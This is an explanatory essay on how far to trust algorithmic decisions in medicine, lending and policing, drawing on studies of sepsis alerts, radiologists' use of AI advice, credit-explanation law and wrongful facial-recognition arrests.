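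Measured performance also depends on whether researchers score each hospital stay or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston without adjusting it to their patients. The result was 0.86 when they took one score for each hospital stay. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a doctor on the ward would see them, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often silence alerts for a few hours to spare their staff, but simulating this reduced the result to 0.53, barely better than guessing. These figures come from a preprint on one hospital network, and the four health systems in the larger study had better results even when the researchers judged each prediction separately.

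A sepsis alert can also make itself more likely to be counted as correct. In both of the 2026 studies, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and Currey's team found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. Tuttle's team avoided it by testing the model while doctors could not see its scores.

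### What radiologists do with good advice

A system with an excellent record can still fail to help if doctors use it badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone or with an AI system's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not.

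The radiologists did take the AI's advice into account, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. The advice helped when the AI's predictions were confident but did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treating its estimate as independent evidence although both estimates were based on the same X-ray.

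Good advice can be harmful if it leads a doctor to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of disease, and a faint shadow on a scan raises it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI also reports 75%. A radiologist who treats this as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, and becomes 90% sure. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its report adds no evidence and she should stay at 75%. Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value but, according to the researchers' model, could not by itself make her less accurate.

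They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue for giving AI and radiologists separate roles. MASAI partly separated the roles by letting the program decide how many radiologists would read a mammogram, but those radiologists still saw its marks.

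The experiment has limits. The AI dates from 2019, and the radiologists had only a short introduction to it. Most of the chest conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy was measured by agreement with a panel of five specialists.

Other experiments find the opposite mistake, which is relying on AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and his co-authors had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Following useful advice will sometimes lead to mistakes, but these suggestions were wrong too often to justify relying on them so heavily.

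Experience seemed to offer more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%. The most experienced readers did not change their ratings. Because the study had so few readers and Dratsch's experts were less steady, it is uncertain whether other experts would do as well.

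Both experiments used planted or selected mistakes, so they don't measure how often doctors are misled in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the clots the AI flagged and 97% of its all-clears. They rejected 30% of flagged clots at first but 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

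The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. Deaths among patients did not change while each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, which is reassuring. But deaths have many causes, so a few more missed clots or unnecessary treatments might not noticeably change the total. To find out whether radiologists were still checking, a hospital would have to recheck a sample of the scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

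### Whether doctors lose the ability to check

Doctors can overrule an AI system only if they can still do the task themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the clinics introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

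The study was observational, and the researchers could only partly correct for differences between the patients before and after. They also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years. If AI was responsible, doctors may have become less attentive without losing the skill.

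A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
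| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. The doctors did not lose skill, but they did not clearly learn anything lasting either. For the experienced group, the results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. It may also matter that the Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI entirely, while the Polish doctors still used it for other patients and may have come to expect its help.

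### Advice from language models

Advice from a chatbot covers a whole case, including what to ask, what to suspect and what to do next. Ethan Goh and his co-authors ran two of the best-known randomised trials, both using written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) tested 50 American doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on average, compared with 74% for those with only their usual sources, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2025 trial of decisions about treatment and care, with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

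Doctors also do worse when an AI gives them wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and his co-authors gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI that included checking its answers.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, came closer to everyday care. It covered nearly 40,000 visits. Some of the clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them only when it found a possible mistake. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better. OpenAI had an interest in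 the result, and fewer errors need not mean healthier patients, but the design let clinicians form their own view before they saw the model's feedback. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in all these trials. Better models will give wrong advice less often, but doctors may also become less likely to check it.

### What patients fear

Many patients resist medical AI even when they believe it performs as well as a doctor. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment and told them all that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with just over a quarter when it was a computer.

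The researchers attribute this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and overlook what is special about her. People who saw themselves as more unusual than others resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the individual, or when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

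The fear that a program will overlook what is unusual about a patient is partly mistaken. A program can take account of thousands of facts about a patient, more than any doctor could keep in mind. But it can still miss the unusual fact if that fact isn't among them, or if it hasn't learned from enough people who share it. The AI in Agarwal's experiment was given only the X-ray, and the radiologists did better when they could read the patient's history. A patient with an uncommon condition would have been right to want somebody to read her history. Describing a system as "personalised" could remove her reluctance to rely on it without giving the system any more information.

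Recent surveys suggest that patients want AI to explain itself and doctors to lead decisions. In a study published in 2025, Felix Busch and his co-authors surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries. About 58% viewed AI in healthcare favourably, about 70% preferred AI that could explain itself, and 73% preferred doctors to lead decisions, even with a "slight" loss of accuracy. Unlike the survey by Keswani and colleagues, this one mentioned the loss, but it left "slight" undefined, so patients could imagine a loss they found acceptable. In a 2025 American survey by Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt, 66% of adults had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Because this distrust concerns institutions, more accurate AI would not necessarily reduce it.

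### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly accept a tested record as enough. In the United States, a company that sells diagnostic software as a medical device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the software is safe and effective. Often the company need only show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, and tests on stored images may be enough for that. The FDA does not usually require a randomised trial like MASAI. Agarwal and colleagues note that approved tools seldom work alone and instead support a doctor who makes the decision.

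The FDA partly addresses the problem of updates by letting a company submit a plan in advance that lists its intended changes, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. After approval, companies must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports work for a machine that burns a patient, but if a program starts to miss slightly more tumours, people may never recognise that it is at fault. Under European law, makers of medical devices must collect evidence on performance throughout a product's life, which is better suited to detecting gradual decline.

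Neither the FDA nor European device law generally requires software to explain each result. American law does reward explanation in one situation. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device, provided that it does not analyse images and that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The law thus relies on the doctor's check instead of the regulator's. The experiments on explanations give reason to doubt that this is enough, because a busy doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so, or may not notice when it is wrong. In 2022, four years after Epic's first sepsis model entered hospitals, the FDA said that software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis does not qualify for the exemption, because doctors have too little time to review its recommendations.

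The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret the output, and to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. But this right applies to a separate list of uses that excludes most medical devices, so it usually wouldn't cover a patient whose scan a program has misread.

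## Credit decisions, where the law asks for reasons

The AI Act's list includes systems that judge creditworthiness, so loan applicants have a stronger claim to an explanation than most patients. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. A rejected applicant wants to know why so that she can correct a mistake or improve her chances, but the best available prediction of whether she will repay, which is what the lender needs, may come from a model its own staff cannot understand.

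### From a prediction to a reason

A lender trains a credit model on past loans, using what it knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower later fell seriously behind. Many of these models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, as Epic's second sepsis model does. For each new applicant, the model calculates p, the probability of default. The lender then needs a cut-off. If a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $1,800, lending is profitable on average when

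(1 − p) × $200 > p × $1,800,

which means when p is below 10%.

The model outputs a single number, so the lender needs another step to produce reasons. Software compares the applicant with a reference group and divides the difference in predicted risk among the facts about her, often using Shapley values. The lender then picks the few facts that counted most against her and turns them into standard phrases called reason codes, such as "proportion of balances to credit limits too high".

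The choice of reference group can change the main reason. The official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on notices of refusal, lets lenders compare an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose that a lender awards points for three factors and requires a total of 100, and that an applicant scores 90:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
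|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 35 | 55 |
| Income | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 130 |

Two correct calculations can give different main reasons for rejecting the same applicant, depending on whom she is compared with. She is 15 points short on card balances and only 5 short on credit history compared with people who just passed, so the main reason is her balances. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points short on balances and 25 short on history, which makes her history the main reason.

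If the lender tells an applicant who is 10 points short of getting a loan that her balances are too high, she can pay off some debt. She may conclude that she can only wait if it tells her instead that her credit history is too short. Giving both reasons would help, but a real model may use hundreds of factors, and comparing her with a different reference group could then drop a reason from the notice. In a machine-learning model the factors also interact, so paying off debt could change how much her short history counts against her.

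### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice, which must either give the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them. The commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The applicant in the example might therefore learn that her balances mattered but not how much lower they would have to be for approval.

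In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The bureau noted, much as Rudin had, that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible with some models.

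Lenders often choose their reasons from Regulation B's sample form, which lists 23 reasons and one open-ended option, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders not to rely on the form when none of its reasons is accurate and specific. If a model marked an applicant down because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

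Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau's description of the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give specific reasons now that the circulars have been withdrawn. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice on how lawyers can still use them in court (NCLC (2025)). But the bureau's official position that an opaque model is no excuse for failing to give reasons is no longer in effect, and a lender that tested its reason codes carefully because of the circulars now has less incentive to do so. Because a wrong reason code looks just like a right one, applicants are unlikely to notice if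 lenders test less carefully.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, such as a credit refusal, based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human involvement, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

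Companies could once avoid these rules by splitting the decision between them. The credit agency would say that it only calculated a score, and the bank would say that its own staff made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives the score a determining role. Without this ruling, an applicant could have demanded reasons only from the bank, which did not know how the agency had reached its score.

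In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what an applicant can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment.

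The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that the system's complexity did not remove the duty to provide one. Rudin had doubted whether European law required explanations to be accurate, and this wording suggests that it does. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

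That is a counterfactual explanation, and it would help the applicant in the example more than an American notice would. The lender could tell her that she would have passed with 10 more points for her card balances, or with 10 more for her credit history. She would know that either change was enough, and the choice of reference group would no longer matter. The lender could still mislead her by mentioning only the change she could not make.

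Checking whether an explanation is true is harder for the applicant. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, which she could have used to check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to all of this. If a company thinks the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore held that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. This lets somebody check the explanation, but the applicant may have to go to court first and then trust the judge's assessment.

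Article 86 of the AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives a person a further right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the organisation's decision. The decision must have significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off each refusal. The right applies only where other European law does not already provide it.

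An amendment has postponed the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. He said customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Others reported similar experiences, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

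The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. In data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results. The bank could identify the reasons, such as debts, income and missed payments, for the decisions people had complained about. Couples who shared their money had assumed they would get the same credit limit, but lenders assess each person's credit history separately. Somebody who has always used a card on a partner's account may have little history of her own.

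The department still criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The required adverse-action notices would not have prevented all the complaints. A person who receives a card with a low limit has not been refused credit, so the lender generally need not send her one if she did not ask for a particular amount.

The bank might have calmed some customers by telling them at once that it looked at each spouse's own borrowing. But reasons alone could not have cleared it of discrimination, because a lender can give every woman an accurate reason and still treat women worse as a group. The investigators therefore had to compare hundreds of thousands of cases. Their finding also covered only unlawful discrimination. A model that gives higher scores for a long credit history can disadvantage people whose partners held the accounts, even if it scores everyone with the same history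 alike.

### Who gains from a more complex model

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther used data on millions of American mortgages to compare logistic regression with a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The machine-learning model predicted defaults more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to get a lower estimated risk when it replaced logistic regression.

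Fuster and his co-authors found that most of the effect came from the new model's greater flexibility, not from its ability to infer borrowers' race from other facts about them. For example, suppose the risk of default is low across a wide range of incomes but rises steeply at the bottom. A model that can only fit a straight line will underestimate the risk for the poorest borrowers and overestimate it for those in the middle. A flexible model corrects both errors, which raises the estimated risk for any group with many members at the bottom, even if the model has no information about race.

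The researchers then estimated what would happen if lenders set their interest rates with the new model. Slightly more people would get a mortgage, and the gap in acceptance between racial groups would narrow a little, but the gap in interest rates would widen. These estimates come from a simulated market and from people who already had mortgages, so they are uncertain for people lenders had refused. Still, they suggest that a more accurate model can make loans more expensive for a disadvantaged group. Reason codes would not reveal this, because "income" could be a true reason for every borrower affected.

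In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess consider how a regulator should respond if it can understand only a simple description of a lender's model. The regulator could ban any model too complex to describe in full, or allow complex models and audit a simplified explanation of each. They argue that a ban is wasteful if complexity improves predictions and the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's.

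Most explanation methods try to describe a model's average behaviour as closely as possible, so an audit that relies on them can miss what matters to the regulator, such as a fault that affects only one small group. Blattner and her co-authors recommend explanations designed to detect a particular harm, such as racial disparities. In their tests on consumer credit data, complex models audited this way did better for both lender and regulator than simple, transparent ones.

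This is evidence against Rudin's claim that readable models are usually as good as complex ones for tabular data, although the result depends on which simple models the researchers used for comparison. Targeted audits also help regulators rather than applicants, who still need explanations of their own cases.

### How banks check their own models

People who work with a colleague for years learn when to question that colleague's judgement. Banks cannot count on learning this about a model, so they use model validation, in which staff who did not build the model examine it before the bank uses it and keep checking it afterwards. American supervisors issued guidance on the practice in 2011 and replaced that guidance in April 2026.

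The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They assess whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor whether it gets worse as customers or the economy change. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. Validators therefore look for reasons as well as a good record, which combines two of the main answers to Knight's question.

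The new guidance is looser than this description suggests. It does not require a separate validation team, though having one is common, because the standard is how rigorous the validation is. Banks can use a model before validating it if the need is urgent and they take extra care. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but under the guidance it should still understand and monitor the model.

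The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July 2026. A bank that wanted to use a language model to assess loan applications would therefore have to decide for itself how to validate the model.

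### The loans nobody made

Validators can compare predictions with outcomes only for people who received loans. They cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

A bank's records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid, so they can't show whether refusing them saved money. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, accepts 600 and sees 30 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. If 160 of the 400 people it refused would also have defaulted, the refusals saved it $240,000 at the profit and loss per loan given earlier. If only 20 would have defaulted, the refused applicants were as safe as the accepted ones, and the bank gave up $40,000 in profit and turned away 380 people who would have repaid.

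A bank can test whether its model works by lending to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. In the bad case, 100 such loans would lose about $60,000, which may be a reasonable price for the answer. The bank can also check whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender, but that loan may have been smaller or had a different interest rate, and the data would still omit people who could not borrow anywhere.

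Because no one can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, there is also a limit to what she can do with an explanation. She can prove that the bank recorded a debt she had already paid, but not that she would have repaid the new loan. The bank cannot prove that she would have defaulted either, but its prediction decides whether she gets the money.

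## Policing, where errors are hard to see

A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but police often learn less about whether a prediction was right. If officers patrol a street and no burglary follows, the prediction that sent them there may have been wrong, or their presence may have deterred a burglar. Many crimes also never reach police records. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) cites a government report that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. The selective labels problem is worse here than in lending because crime data depend on where police looked as well as on where crime happened.

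### How a record can confirm itself

Suppose that two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. Residents report 40 in each district, and each of the force's ten patrols discovers three of the rest. With five patrols in each district, the police should record about 55 offences in both. By chance, they record 56 in North and 54 in South. From then on, they send eight patrols to whichever district had the higher figure last time:

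| Month | Patrols in North | Recorded in North | Patrols in South | Recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 56 | 5 | 54 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 2 | 46 |
| Each later month | 8 | 64 | 2 | 46 |
| Whole year | | 760 | | 560 |

After a year, North appears to have 36% more crime, although each district had 1,200 offences. Every recorded offence was real, and each month's figures seem to justify concentrating on North. If the police instead divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the gap would soon close, because residents' reports would bring the two figures together. But even that rule would preserve the gap for offences that only patrols discover, such as drug possession.

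Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this could happen with real data in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They fed police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by the founders of PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions. Surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but the records came mostly from a few poor, largely non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those neighbourhoods and targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they were sent, the algorithm's estimates for those places rose further.

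This was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) points out that it did not use predictions any police force had received. The loop should also be strongest for drug crime, since victims usually report crimes such as burglary. In a 2018 randomised trial in Los Angeles, PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and his colleagues found that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose where to patrol. This suggests the software was no more biased than the analysts, but the analysts may have been biased themselves.

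### Predicting places

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, gave police forces daily lists of boxes, about 500 feet on each side, where it predicted a particular type of crime during a shift. Testing the predictions required records of which boxes officers had visited. Of the 38 places The Markup approached, only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough records. Its officers had entered 129 of 23,760 boxes at the relevant time, and officials said those visits were coincidences. Because the force had largely ignored the software, the predictions could be tested fairly.

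The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of the other 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. These figures make the software look worse than it was, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the types it predicted. A program that predicted each of them once would have had a success rate of 1.4%. The share of crimes the software predicted is more informative. Of the 336 crimes, 34 (10%) fell inside a matching box at the right time.

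The Markup called this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and aggravated assault. By a rough calculation, the boxes for those crimes covered 2% of Plainfield's six or so square miles at any moment, but they contained 20 of the 139 reported, or 14%. However, experienced officers might do as well, because crime is heavily clustered. One study in Seattle found half of all reported incidents on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Nobody tested the software against Plainfield's officers, but the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions.

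Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said that a robbery had happened 10 feet from a predicted spot. With about 80 predictions a day, a few striking successes were likely, and people remember them more easily than thousands of misses. Plainfield stopped using the software, and Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own similar product, but said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

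### Predicting people

Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in shootings, as offenders or victims. In late 2013 a commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit any crimes. McDaniel was on a list of roughly 400 people produced by an algorithm. He later told The Verge that the police attention made neighbours take him for an informant, and that he was shot twice as a result. If he was right, the prediction came true partly because the police acted on it, but it would look like a success in their records.

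Jessica Saunders and her colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied an early version of the list in 2016. People on it were no more likely to be shot than similar people, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a study of the list found no evidence of fewer homicides. Chicago stopped using the scores in 2019. The city's inspector general later criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that they counted arrests that had never led to a conviction.

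Spain's police use a program called VioGén to protect women who report abuse by a partner. An officer asks the woman questions, and the program converts her answers into a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officers can overrule the program but accept its rating about 95% of the time. As with the radiologists who stopped rejecting an AI's findings, the high acceptance rate could mean that the ratings are good or that officers have stopped questioning them.

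By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed since 2007. Of the 98 women whose killings a judicial review examined, the program had rated 55 as being at negligible or low risk. This figure cannot show how well the program separates women in more danger from those in less. Suppose partners kill 1 in 2,000 of 90,000 women rated low risk and 1 in 250 of 10,000 women rated high risk. More women would die in the low-risk group (45, compared with 40), even though those in the high-risk group were eight times as likely to be killed.

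Protection makes the ratings even harder to judge. If police guard a woman with a high rating and she survives, her rating may look like a false alarm. A woman with a low rating gets less protection, so a mistake about her is more likely to end in her death. According to Spain's interior ministry, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported further harm, but others who were harmed may not have gone back to the police.

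A low rating can influence other officials too. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later the father killed both children. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the ministry did not accept a 2018 offer of a free, confidential audit from Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. Eticas (2024) had to audit the program from outside. Published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022), but critics object that the researchers worked on the program with the government.

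*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after questions about whether the program was effective. The new version has no "negligible" level, so every woman gets at least a low risk rating. This change removes the most falsely reassuring label, but it does not make the program better at identifying who is in danger.

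### Facial recognition and what officers failed to check

Mistakes in facial recognition can be easier to prove, because the accused person may be able to show that they were somewhere else. The program turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for photographs with similar numbers. The score it gives each candidate measures that similarity, not the probability that both photographs show the same person. If a search of 10 million photographs wrongly flags one in a million, it will produce about ten innocent people and at most one culprit. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) quotes a lawsuit's point that every candidate is wrong if the culprit is not in the database.

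The best facial recognition programs do very well in laboratory tests on clear photographs, but police often have only a grainy image from a security camera. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that many programs produced far more false matches for black and Asian faces than for white ones. So a program's test results may not apply to the photograph or the person in a particular case.

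In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a man stealing watches. Thubron's *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* reports that the city later paid Williams $300,000. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 such wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

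One of the 15 was Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A search had produced a "93% match". An employee had described the culprit as a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. He had also told an officer by telephone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application did not mention that the image was of poor quality or that a search of number-plate cameras had not found his vehicles in the area. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes a later case involving the same sheriff's office. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville in April 2025, although time cards showed him at work 400 miles away.

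Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody from July 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that a neighbouring force had run a search on the photograph on a fraudster's fake identity card. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that it had also searched with the bank's security images. Nobody had established that the photograph on the card showed the person who was using it. Lipps's bank records later helped to show that she had been in Tennessee. (Part of her detention there also concerned unrelated probation violations.)

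In 2023, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, trusted a facial recognition match over a man's identity documents. A casino's system had identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger was carrying several forms of identification with a different name from the banned man's, including a secure driving licence. The officer suspected him of conspiring with somebody at the motor vehicle department and arrested him, but later testified that the arrest should never have happened. Court filings suggest that Reno police considered the system "so reliable" that they asked the casino to identify suspects for them. Yet nobody seems to have established how reliable it was. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that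 the casino's security director put the rate of false alerts at about 10%, while a former guard put it closer to 50%.

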